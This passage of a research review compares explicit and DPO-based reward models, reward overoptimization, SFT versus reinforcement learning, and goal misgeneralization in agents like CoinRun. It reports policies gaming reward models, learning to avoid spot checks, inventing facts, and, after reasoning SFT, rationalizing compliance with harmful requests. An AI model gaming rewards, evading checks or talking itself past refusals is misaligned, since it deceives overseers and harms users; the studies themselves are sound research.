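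Based on such cases, McKinney and colleagues distinguish using a learned reward to train one policy from reusing it later. Developers who want only the policy that trained alongside the reward model can keep it and discard the reward. The reward may have guided training well, but they have learned a policy, not a reusable description of the task. Anyone who wants to reuse the reward with a new agent or in a new environment has to test it by training an agent from scratch, because the first agent's success doesn't show whether the reward is reliable in states that agent had stopped visiting.

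## How well learned reward models carry over to unfamiliar text

A language model's reward model must score text unlike the answers people compared to train it, such as new wording, a new subject, another language, or the kind of answer that only a heavily trained policy would write. A policy trained with DPO also implies a score for every answer, so researchers can train both kinds of scorer on the same comparisons and check which one still ranks answers correctly when the text changes.

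### Two scores from the same network

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), Razin, Lin and colleagues make this comparison with identical data, loss functions and starting models. A language model converts a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ into a *hidden representation* $h_{x,y}$, a long list of numbers that summarizes the text. An *explicit reward model* adds a scoring head, which is a list of weights $u$, and computes

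$$r_{\text{EX}}(x,y) = u \cdot h_{x,y}.$$

An *implicit reward model* scores an answer by its DPO reward, $\beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, which measures how much more probable training has made the answer. An explicit reward model uses a scoring head instead. Swamy and colleagues found explicit reward models more accurate on held-out comparisons, and Razin and colleagues then asked why such a small difference in design should matter.

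### Shared meaning and shared tokens

Their explanation comes from asking what one training step on a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$ does to the score of some other answer. To keep the mathematics simple, they freeze the hidden representations, so that training an explicit model changes only the scoring head. The score of a new answer $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ then changes in proportion to

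$$h_{\bar x, \bar y} \cdot \big(h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-}\big).$$

A new answer's score rises if its representation resembles the preferred answer's more than the rejected answer's. Words affect the score only through these representations, which encode a good deal of meaning, so a paraphrase of the preferred answer should also score higher.

In an implicit model, training changes the *unembedding vectors* instead. There is one for each token, and they turn a representation into next-token probabilities. Suppose every answer is one token long and people prefer "Yes" to "No". The training step moves only the vectors for "Yes" and "No". The log-probabilities of "Sure" and "Nope" may shift, because all the probabilities have to add up to one, but they shift by the same amount. The two words therefore remain tied however long training lasts. Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model's accuracy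 on pairs of tokens it has never trained on stays at exactly 50% in this setting. An explicit model can rank such pairs correctly if the representations separate good answers from bad ones. (Shawn Im and Yixuan Li had earlier proved that implicit models can generalize to new *prompts* when the possible answers stay the same.)

With longer answers, the result can be worse than a tie. The formula then compares each token of the new answer with each token of the training answers, weighting each comparison by a coefficient that depends on the tokens. Suppose two synonyms each have a probability of 0.4 in the same context and the remaining probability is spread thinly over other words. When training rewards one synonym, the coefficient is about 0.52 for that word and −0.48 for the other. Because the probabilities of all the words that could come next sum to 1, rewarding one word can lower the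 score of its synonym.

Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts that asked whether a model agreed with a statement. They trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer four answers that expressed agreement over four that expressed disagreement. Both kinds of model ranked these answers perfectly, even on new prompts. On paraphrases of the answers, the explicit models still had an accuracy of 1, but the implicit models scored 0.022 on the training prompts and 0.019 on new ones, which means they almost always preferred disagreement. The researchers didn't freeze the representations in this experiment, so the effect doesn't depend on that simplification.

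### New wording and new subjects

Models can overfit unusually easily to a handful of stock answers. Razin and colleagues therefore also trained both kinds of model on two ordinary datasets, one of general chat and one of mathematics, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They tested the models trained on chat with new wording by paraphrasing the answers or translating them into French and Spanish. The table gives average accuracies, and guessing would score 0.5.

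| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Held-out chat | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| Chat | Chat, reworded or translated | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| Mathematics | Held-out mathematics | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another source | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

Explicit models perform better than implicit ones on new wording, but the advantage doesn't extend to new subjects. Among models trained on chat, implicit ones scored about ten points higher on mathematics and code. Training on mathematics didn't help either kind much with chat or code. The theory predicts that explicit models should lose their advantage when the subject changes, but not that implicit models should do better, and Razin and colleagues don't establish why they did.

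Some of these scores may also depend on formatting. The chat models' mathematics tests and the "other source" in the table include problems from a benchmark called RewardBench. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *reWordBench* that the preferred solution to those problems always puts its result in a typeset box, while the rejected one always puts it under an "Answer" heading. A reward model can score much higher or lower on these problems by responding to the format, regardless of what it has learned about mathematics.

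Razin and colleagues tested two simpler explanations for the gap in accuracy, and neither accounted for it. Explicit models were still more accurate when trained on the representations of all the intermediate tokens, and leaving the reference model out of the implicit models' score did not close the gap. Explicit models also gave good and bad answers scores that were further apart, which Razin and colleagues had previously found to make reinforcement learning easier.

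### Recognizing a cycle without being able to find one

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can learn to recognize correct answers without learning to produce them. This refutes another explanation for why such a model might judge badly, suggested by the generation-verification gap, which is that it is also a policy and so has to learn both tasks. To prefer correct answers by a margin of $\delta$, the model only needs to make them more probable by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$, which is about 148 if $\delta/\beta = 5$. A model that starts with one chance in a trillion of writing a correct answer can then judge every answer correctly while still needing nearly seven billion attempts, on average, to write one.

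They confirmed this with *Hamiltonian cycles*, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is believed to be very hard in general. Each prompt described a network, the preferred answer was a valid cycle, and the rejected answer was an ordering of the points that did not form one. On new networks, the implicit models identified the valid cycle with 0.993 accuracy, compared with 0.980 for the explicit models. When asked to produce cycles, the implicit models never produced a correct one, even for the networks they had trained on.

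This result weakens one part of the proper-learning hypothesis. Swamy and colleagues argued that DPO's scores are less accurate on held-out comparisons because fitting them requires learning something as complicated as the policy. The experiment shows that a network can learn accurate implicit scores without learning to generate good answers, so low accuracy on comparisons is not evidence of a generation-verification gap. Sensitivity to particular tokens explains the low accuracy at least as well.

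The hypothesis also says that two-stage training produces better *policies* because it searches only among those that suit a simple objective. Accuracy as a judge is not the quality of the final policy, so this claim survives. Razin and colleagues say themselves that a generation-verification gap may still explain why RLHF often produces better policies than DPO. Their implicit models could recognize a cycle but not write one, which is just the situation in which a second stage would have something to add. (In practice it would struggle here, because a policy that never samples a correct cycle never receives the reward for one.)

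Razin and colleagues suggest that reliance on tokens could also explain part of the difference between the policies. But it doesn't obviously explain why the advantage of two-stage training nearly vanished in Swamy and colleagues' test with two-word summaries, since Razin and colleagues prove that implicit models fail on new tokens when answers are very short. The likely words in those summaries may have been common enough in the training data to avoid that problem, but neither explanation yet accounts for all the results.

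### From one language to another

A good translation changes nearly every token of an answer but little of its meaning. A reward model that scores answers from hidden representations should therefore still work on translated text, provided that the underlying model represents both languages in similar ways. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, trained reward models on human judgements in one language and used them to improve policies in another. They tested summarization in six languages and open-ended conversation in three.

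Human judges consistently preferred the improved model to the SFT model it started from, in 70% or more of cases for some languages. Reusing the reward model directly had an average win rate of 58.8%, slightly better than the 57.5% from translating the judgements and training a new one.

Surprisingly, a reward model from another language sometimes produced a better policy than one trained in the policy's own language. Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model picks up accidental preferences for particular words, and a policy that writes in the same language can exploit them. A policy that writes in Spanish rarely uses the English words that an English reward model overrates. The evidence for this explanation is thin, because how often each word appeared in an answer predicted reward scores only slightly better when the languages matched ($R^2$ of 0.65 against 0.63).

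Demonstrations did not transfer as easily. Training the starting policy on SFT data translated from another language made it substantially worse, though much of the drop came from stylistic differences between the languages' datasets. The drop was smaller when the data for every language came from a single source.

These experiments show that a reward model can transfer, but they don't compare it with DPO, so they can't show that it transfers better than a policy fitted to the same judgements. They also cover tasks where a good answer in one language remains good in another. Wu and colleagues expect less transfer when what counts as a good answer depends on culture. All the languages they used had a good deal of training data.

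A reward model's accuracy in the new language poorly predicted how much it would help there. Across language pairs, the rankings by accuracy and by final win rate were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.1, where 1 is perfect agreement). The Vietnamese reward model was hardly more accurate than always giving the most common verdict, yet policies trained on it improved. This is another reason not to treat accuracy on fixed pairs of answers as a measure of the resulting policy.

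### Rewording, requests and values

Explicit reward models handle rewording poorly, though better than implicit ones do. Wu and colleagues' *reWordBench* alters RewardBench's questions and answers in 28 ways that should leave the ranking unchanged, such as paraphrasing, adding typing errors, and inserting irrelevant comments in code. One conventionally trained reward model's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 78.3% on chat and from 86.6% to 65.9% on reasoning. Swapping the formats of the right and wrong answers to math problems cut one leading model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%.

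Training can reduce this sensitivity. When Wu and colleagues penalized a reward model for scoring paraphrases differently, its average drop on chat shrank from 15.3 to 7.9 points. It also became more robust to alterations not used in training, but lost about three points on the original chat questions. Policies trained with such reward models beat policies trained with ordinary ones in up to 59% of comparisons.

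A good reward model must also change its ranking when the request changes. For *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) wrote four answers to each question in different styles, then wrote a prompt for each answer that made it the best of the four. One prompt asked for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asked for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. The best of 24 reward models ranked 70% of pairs correctly but picked the right answer out of four only 49% of the time.

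Zhou and Li tested an explicit reward model and a DPO policy with the same underlying network, Tulu 3 8B. The explicit model scored 62.7% on pairs, and the DPO policy's implicit reward scored 55.4%, not far above guessing. This fits Razin and colleagues' results, but the comparison is looser because Zhou and Li used ready-made models whose training they did not control.

Larger reward models don't reliably solve the problem either. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests preferences specific to individual users, a reward model with 20 billion parameters was less accurate than a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family on all three groups of topics.

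A reward model's values depend on the language model it is built on as well as the comparisons it is trained on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, used reward models to score every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

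Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on identical comparisons and measured how highly each model ranked words about individual achievement and words about relationships. With 77,000 comparisons, the difference between the Llama and Gemma models narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped. Roughly 100,000 comparisons closed most of the difference, but did not close the gap between either model and Qwen, a third model family.

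The original language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they assigned to these words, before any reward training. We should expect this if explicit reward models generalize through representations learned in pretraining. The representations that let a model recognize a paraphrase can also supply preferences on matters that the comparisons barely cover. The resulting objective carries over to new text, but part of it did not come from the people whose judgements trained it.

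Benchmark rankings are a poor guide to reward models' social biases. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) compared 24 models' RewardBench scores with their behaviour on social questions. Models with higher scores tended to avoid racial and religious stereotypes more (correlations of 0.56 and 0.52) but, if anything, avoided gender stereotypes less (−0.37).

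Tests of values can also be sensitive to wording. In one test, Ghazaryan and Dönmez measured how well reward models distinguish morally acceptable actions from unacceptable ones. Of the five models they studied closely, the one with the highest RewardBench score was 39% accurate with a generic prompt and 99.6% accurate with a prompt that explained the task. A reward model may therefore fail on an unfamiliar moral question only because the prompt didn't make the task clear.

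### Optimizing into the reward model's mistakes

None of these accuracy tests used answers from the policy being trained. In the second stage of two-stage training, the policy writes the answers, and training pushes it towards those the reward model scores highest. Some of these are good answers, but others are answers the reward model scores too highly. *Overoptimization* occurs when further training raises the reward model's score but no longer improves the answers, or makes them worse.

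In an example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a model can give three answers, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the reward model scores them 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, overrating the rare, bad answer. The reward model ranks 92% of randomly sampled pairs of different answers correctly, because nearly all of those pairs consist of the two common answers. The table shows the outcome of the second stage for two penalty weights $\beta$, where the smaller weight means harder optimization.

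| | Average score from reward model | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| $\beta = 0.02$ | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Mild optimization mostly shifts probability from the middling answer to the best one. Under strong optimization, the model gives the rare answer 86% of the time.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton established this pattern for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used a stronger "gold" reward model as a stand-in for true quality. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the ordinary reward model's score kept rising, while the gold score peaked and then fell, as recounted in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that overoptimization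 also appears with DPO, which has no separate reward model, and with picking the highest-scoring of several samples.

The gold score sometimes levels off without falling much, as it did in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026). Wang, Du and colleagues trained small Qwen and Llama policies against reward models from both families, and averaged two larger reward models to get a gold score. By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the gain in the reward model's score had no matching gain in the gold score. This share grew during training, in one run from 7% after 50 steps to 39% after 600. Wang and colleagues attribute the levelling off to the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

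The experiment by Wang and colleagues also shows that a reward model's accuracy is a poor predictor of how policies optimized against it will behave. They trained the Qwen and Llama reward models on the same pool of comparisons, giving the stronger Qwen model fewer examples so that both had a held-out accuracy of 79.8%. Neither model checked facts. The Qwen model tended to reward confident detail, and policies trained on it invented information about nonexistent books, laws and towns in at least 97% of tests. The Llama model gave higher scores to answers that explained how to look something up, and the two kinds of policy trained on it left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered.

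Unfamiliar prompts can make the damage worse. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models using written marking criteria as the reward, instead of a learned scorer, and tested them on questions from a different source. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and averaged 28.2% over the last 200 of 600 steps, while the score being optimized climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. The average reward on the training questions was above 94% late in both runs, so tracking it would not have revealed the decline.

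One remedy is to keep checking the policy's new answers against a better judge. Wang and colleagues gave each training answer a fixed chance of being scored by that judge instead of the reward model, with a penalty if the reward model had overrated it by too much. They varied the chance of a check and the size of the penalty while keeping the expected penalty the same. Raising the chance from 2% to 20% improved the final policy's win rate by about four points, whereas rare checks with heavy penalties were barely better than none. They also tried checking only answers that one reward model scored much higher than another did. Slightly more answers than expected then had a score difference just below the threshold for a check, an early sign that the policy was learning to avoid checks.

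## How fine-tuned language models behave outside their training data

Most studies of how fine-tuned models handle unfamiliar prompts compare supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning. These comparisons usually can't isolate the effect of optimizing an objective rather than imitating examples, because three other things also differ between the two models.

Experiments that compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) often give the reinforcement learning model extra data, such as human comparisons that the SFT model never sees. The reward often comes from a program that checks answers, which works for mathematics and games but not for most human values. An experiment with such a reward can't show whether a learned objective would generalize, because its objective isn't learned. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own samples, including the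 failures, while SFT normally uses successful answers from another source. DAgger, an imitation learning method, benefits from similar practice without a reward function, so practice alone could explain a difference between the two models.

### Summaries, cards and street directions

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made one of the early comparisons of RLHF and SFT. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts and tested it on news articles. They also tested existing instruction-following models on prompts from other sources. With GPT-4 as the judge, RLHF generalized better than SFT, particularly when the new inputs differed most from the training inputs, but its answers were much less varied. Because the reward was learned, the result is relevant to human values. However, the summarization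 reward model was trained on about 64,000 human comparisons that were not used to train the SFT model, and only the RLHF model was trained on its own samples.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), whose title became the dominant slogan in the debate, compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL). A model received some initial SFT, then continued from the same checkpoint with either more SFT or RL, using equal computation. In one task, the model had to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. Under the rules given in the prompts, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model followed walking directions, answering with compass points in training and with words such as "left" and "slightly right" in the test.

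Reinforcement learning raised the success rate under the new card rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while more SFT lowered it to 3.4%. In the text version of the walking task, the share of correct steps rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 1.3% with SFT, probably because the SFT model kept answering with compass points.

Reinforcement learning differed from SFT in three ways that affect this comparison: the reward came from a checker, the model trained on its own attempts, and those attempts were data that SFT did not have. The gain from reinforcement learning depended heavily on the checker's feedback. The model's score under the new card rule improved by about 6 points when it could revise an answer over as many as ten rounds of checking, but by about half a point with a single round.

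The tests also resemble the corridor with the coin, because every training prompt stated the same rule. "Follow the rule in the prompt" and "always count a king as 10" therefore fit the SFT data equally well and earned the same reward in reinforcement learning. The starting model could already follow a new rule to some extent, an ability that reinforcement learning preserved and SFT largely destroyed. The result may therefore depend more on how much each method changes the model than on what the model learns about the objective.

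### Giving SFT better data

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, 2025) found that models trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on fixed instructions kept applying the meanings they had learned when the instructions changed. Varying the training prompts largely removed the problem by giving the models evidence that those meanings could change. Adding demonstrations with written-out reasoning also helped on harder problems, such as sums with five cards. With both changes, SFT matched or beat the reinforcement-learning baselines.

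Reinforcement learning also selects its data in a way that SFT can imitate. Many of these experiments use an algorithm called GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores each answer relative to the group's average. If the answers are all right or all wrong, every relative score is zero and the model learns nothing from the scores. Problems that are too easy or too hard therefore have little influence. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) applied a similar filter to SFT data for models that process both images and text. For a 7-billion-parameter model, SFT on medium-difficulty examples beat GRPO by 0.93 points on unfamiliar tests. Removing only the hard examples widened the lead to 2.62 points.

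Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, looked at the amount of data. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other tasks, including science, planning and reading. Reinforcement learning raised the average on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct solution per problem did worse, but reinforcement learning had used eight attempts per problem. Hou and colleagues therefore built larger SFT datasets:

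- With about 39,000 solutions, matching the number of correct attempts in reinforcement learning, SFT came close to the reinforcement-learning result.
- With about 138,000, matching all the attempts, it did as well or better, even though some 98,000 of those solutions had wrong final answers.
- With the same total, but 90% of the solutions from the model already trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from a larger model, SFT did better than reinforcement learning.

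Most of the demonstrations in the best mixture came from a policy that had already optimized the objective through reinforcement learning, so SFT was copying that policy's outputs. The experiment shows that SFT can pass on what a policy learned through optimization, but not that developers could have skipped the optimization.

The way tests score answers may also explain some of the gap between the methods. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, the reinforcement-learning model scored 45.7%, and the SFT model trained on the larger model's solutions scored 1.1%. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the scoring program probably couldn't find an answer in the expected format. A 44.6-point gap on one task moves an average over twelve tasks by 3.7 points.

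Hou and colleagues also analyse a small theoretical model in which each question has $K$ correct answers, reached by different methods, and the demonstrations mostly show the same one. Reinforcement learning rewards any correct answer, so it learns all $K$ equally and can handle new questions that only one of the methods solves. SFT can do so if that method makes up at least $1/\log K$ of the demonstrations. If the share is $1/K$ or less, SFT is right at most half the time. In this model, the objective generalizes better than the examples because it accepts good answers that the demonstrator rarely gives. But the theory uses the true reward, and a learned reward might miss the rare methods too.

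### Longer training and one result in the other direction

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that some earlier studies stopped SFT too soon. They trained Qwen models on about 20,000 mathematics solutions with long written reasoning. After one pass through the data, a 14-billion-parameter model had improved at mathematics but had gained little, or become worse, at other tasks. After eight passes, its score on graduate-level science questions had risen from 44.1% to 63.3%, and its score on programming problems from 37.5% to 55.1%. Performance on several unfamiliar tasks fell early in training and then recovered. A smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or nothing from the same data.

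Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with GRPO, using the same starting model, problems and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests. The researchers don't claim a general advantage for SFT, because the total computation differed and GRPO is sensitive to reward design. The SFT model also learned from solutions written by a 32-billion-parameter model, while the GRPO model had to find its own.

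Some recent evidence, however, favours reinforcement learning over SFT. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), researchers trained models on one task about predicting their own behaviour and tested them on others. With a Llama model, all three training recipes that included SFT scored below the untrained model on the combined tests, while all three that used only reinforcement learning scored above it. Reinforcement learning also did best with a Qwen model. The researchers again attribute SFT's weaker results to the format of the answers, because SFT had trained the model to complete text in a single format and the new tests required several.

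Developers usually combine the methods, starting with supervised fine-tuning. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes conflicting results on whether that first step helps. Researchers traced some of the apparent gains from newer combinations to bugs in the training software. After they fixed the bugs, the usual sequence performed best.

Together, these studies don't support a general rule that SFT memorizes. They also can't settle whether optimizing a learned objective generalizes better than imitation because, apart from Kirk and colleagues' study, they mostly use rewards that a program can check.

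### Learning a reward from the demonstrations

A fairer test is to infer a reward from the same demonstrations that SFT copies. Several groups had tried this with language models by 2024, when Markus Wulfmeier and colleagues applied IRL to fixed sets of demonstrations. Zeng and colleagues report that the method performed well while keeping answers more varied, and that it produced a usable reward as well as a policy. Hao Sun and Mihaela van der Schaar trained a classifier to distinguish a model's answers after SFT from its answers before SFT, then used the classifier to pick the best of several answers. They compared two versions of the same model to reduce the risk that the classifier would learn to recognize an answer's source instead of its quality.

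Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that SFT is itself a form of IRL under certain assumptions. For a language model, we can write

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}.$$

A method called inverse soft-Q learning looks for the $Q$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \big(Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_{t+1})\big)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_0)\big],$$

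where $H$ is the length of the answer. Each term in the sum is the reward that $Q$ implies for one token. If we replace $Q(s_t,a_t)$ with $\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) + V(s_t)$, the values of successive states cancel, leaving only $V(s_0)$ at the start and $V(s_H)$ at the end. The last term of the objective removes the first of these, and the second is zero because the answer is complete. What remains is the sum of $\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ over the expert's tokens, which is exactly what SFT maximizes.

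The proof assumes that later tokens count as much as earlier ones, that each token is appended to the text, and that the method doesn't penalize complicated rewards. The first two assumptions suit language models well. The third leaves the reward class unrestricted, so the theorem doesn't give SFT the advantage that two-stage training is supposed to get from a simple objective. The implied reward, $\log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - V(s')$, is one member of the family that Cao and colleagues found to fit any soft-optimal expert. Li and colleagues also prove that errors in the reward are no larger than a fixed multiple of errors in the policy, but that result requires the kind of reward penalty that the first proof excludes.

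If the reward contains no more than the policy does, optimizing it should bring no improvement. Li and colleagues did get an improvement, but with a different reward:

$$\hat r(s,a) = \log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{half}}(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi_{\text{half}}$ is the same model halfway through SFT. A token whose probability rose from 10% to 20% in the second half of training scores about 0.69, and one that fell from 20% to 10% scores −0.69. Reinforcement learning on this reward therefore pushes the model further in the direction in which SFT was already moving it.

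Li and colleagues tested the method on four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. SFT and reinforcement learning used the same 100,000 prompts and demonstrations, and the test prompts came from other collections. The policies trained with reinforcement learning beat the SFT policies in 55% to 67% of comparisons. When the reward was only the SFT model's log-probabilities, the win rate was 40% to 51%, which is no real gain. They attribute this to a bias towards short answers, since every extra token lowers the total log-probability.

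The timing of the reward also mattered. When the researchers gave the whole reward at the end of the answer instead of token by token, the Mistral model's win rate on one test fell from 61.0% to 46.6%. The total reward for each answer was the same, so the difference came from the optimization, not the objective. Part of the improvement over SFT could also come from the optimization. The experiment also lacks a matching test on familiar prompts, so we can't tell whether the advantage over SFT grows or shrinks on unfamiliar ones.

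### A reward with eight ingredients

Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, restrict the reward much more tightly. Their method, PARED, describes each answer by eight numbers: ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness, its length, and the shares of several topics in it. As in adversarial IRL, a classifier learns to distinguish the demonstrations from the model's own answers, but it uses only these numbers, their squares and their products. An answer's reward is the logarithm of the classifier's estimated probability that it is a demonstration. The researchers train the model on this reward with reinforcement learning, while repeatedly refitting the classifier to the model's latest answers.

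The main experiment used a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and prompts from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. Despite the paper's title, the demonstrations came from GPT-5.1, which wrote separate answers for adults and children. Another language model compared each trained model's answers with those of the original model. The table shows the win rates, excluding ties.

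| Training | 500 demonstrations | 4,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.9% | 79.0% |
| PARED without SFT | 64.6% | 72.1% |
| SFT, then PARED | 65.5% | 85.8% |
| SFT, then DPO | not tested | 82.0% |
| Ratings alone as the reward, without SFT | not tested | 72.4% |
| SFT, then ratings alone as the reward | not tested | 73.8% |

The results without SFT fit the statistical argument for a small reward class. Learning a simple reward worked better than imitation when there were few demonstrations, but imitation worked better when there were more, as we would expect if the simple reward leaves out some of what the demonstrations contain.

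PARED also used information that SFT didn't have, namely ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness from a separate 27-billion-parameter model. Without SFT, rewarding those ratings directly worked as well as PARED, so learning from the demonstrations seems to have added nothing. After SFT, learning from the demonstrations added about 12 points, which is better evidence that they show how to weigh the ratings against each other and against length. PARED had a smaller lead over DPO, which trains the model to prefer the demonstrations to its own answers, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap.

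The choice of reward features could reverse the ranking. When Wiliński and colleagues removed length from the reward, the win rate of PARED without SFT rose from 72.1% to 84.6%, above that of SFT. With length included and the classifier frozen, the SFT model overoptimized the reward. Its answers averaged 1,480 tokens instead of 574, and its win rate fell to 58.1%. Refitting the classifier prevented this. Restricting the reward class therefore helped or hurt depending on which features the researchers included, much as it did with state-only rewards for simulated robots.

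None of these experiments tested the models in unfamiliar situations, because the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. Wiliński and colleagues repeated the experiment with another dataset, where PARED without SFT beat SFT by 71.7% to 56.1%, but they trained new models on that dataset first. With a Gemma model on the original prompts, SFT followed by PARED reached 61.8%, while SFT followed by training on the ratings alone reached 75.9%. Learning the reward from demonstrations is therefore not reliably better, even on familiar prompts.

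### Skills that carry over and values that don't

Most of the tests above measure only skill, such as solving a new kind of puzzle. A test of values needs a case like the moved coin. Suppose that the user's beliefs are correct in every training conversation. A model can then score perfectly by telling the truth or by agreeing with the user, whether it learns from demonstrations or from a reward. These two behaviors differ only when the user is wrong and the model knows it. Any comparison of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on such cases would have to check separately what each trained model knows and what it tells the user.

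Studies of bad conduct would need the same care. If training a model to cheat on one task makes it dishonest elsewhere, the cause could be the cheating or the training method. To separate them, researchers would have to train one model on demonstrations of cheating and reward another for the same cheating. The comparisons by Chu, Hou, Li, Wiliński and their respective colleagues were designed for other purposes and don't answer these questions. Wiliński and colleagues include harmful requests, but their win rates combine harmlessness with helpfulness and style. Ren and colleagues' comparison of SFT with GRPO includes two truthfulness tests among its general tests, and results across the general tests were mixed. A model can also fail a truthfulness test because it doesn't know the answer.

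Ren and colleagues' work on refusals gives a clearer view of values after SFT. They gave harmful requests to three models trained on mathematics solutions. All three complied substantially more often than before, although the training had nothing to do with such requests. Training on the same problems and final solutions without the long reasoning increased compliance much less. After training with long reasoning, the models often produced justifications for helping, such as that a request was "for educational purposes". Ren and colleagues found signs of this in 67.3% of responses after training with long reasoning, 31.0% after training without it, and 6.3% before either kind of training.

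They suggest that the model had learned to persist until it found a way around an obstacle, and that it came to treat its own reluctance as another obstacle. This would be the kind of failure Langosco and colleagues describe, in which a skill carries over to new prompts but the restraint on its use does not. The evidence for this mechanism is only suggestive, because the long solutions also contain far more text, and training on them may simply have changed the models more.

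The safety test compared SFT models with the same models before SFT, so it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning would have done better. If persistence is the cause, reinforcement learning on mathematics could well have a similar effect, because rewarding correct answers also favours persistence and does nothing to encourage refusing harmful requests.

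## Agents trained on the right reward that pursue the wrong goal

Two-stage training can fail because the learned reward is wrong, or because the policy pursues a different goal in new situations even though the reward was right. Researchers can isolate the second failure by training an agent on the true reward and then changing its environment. If the agent stays competent but pursues the wrong goal, a better reward model would not have prevented the failure.

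### A coin at the end of every level

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and rewarded them only for reaching it. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in random places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

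An agent that ignores the coin still bumps into it sometimes, so a raw success rate is misleading. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The difference may only reflect the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the original experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and also tried an invisible coin. Their agent collected almost the same reward whether or not it could see the coin.

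When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in just 2% of the training levels, the agents pursued it far more reliably in the tests, and moving it in more levels helped further. Shah and colleagues found that training with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level taught their agent to find them throughout the level. The networks could therefore learn the intended goal, but the usual training levels did not reward it any more than running right.

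Varied training doesn't always fix this so quickly. In a maze game where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, agents learned to go to the corner. When the cheese was instead placed at random within a region around the corner, they still used the corner as a guide until that region was quite large. In another maze, agents learned to reach a yellow line. When they later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, they went for the gem 89% of the time. The training reward was correct, but it didn't show whether colour or shape mattered.

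Langosco and colleagues also found two different wrong goals in a single agent. Their training method, PPO, uses an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. In CoinRun, the critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the positions the critic valued most.

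### Shields, bad guides and needless questions

Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization covers any learning system, not just those trained by reinforcement learning. A system misgeneralizes its goal when its behaviour in a new setting fits some other goal, even though it could achieve the intended one there, either as it is or after slight tuning. The definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally.

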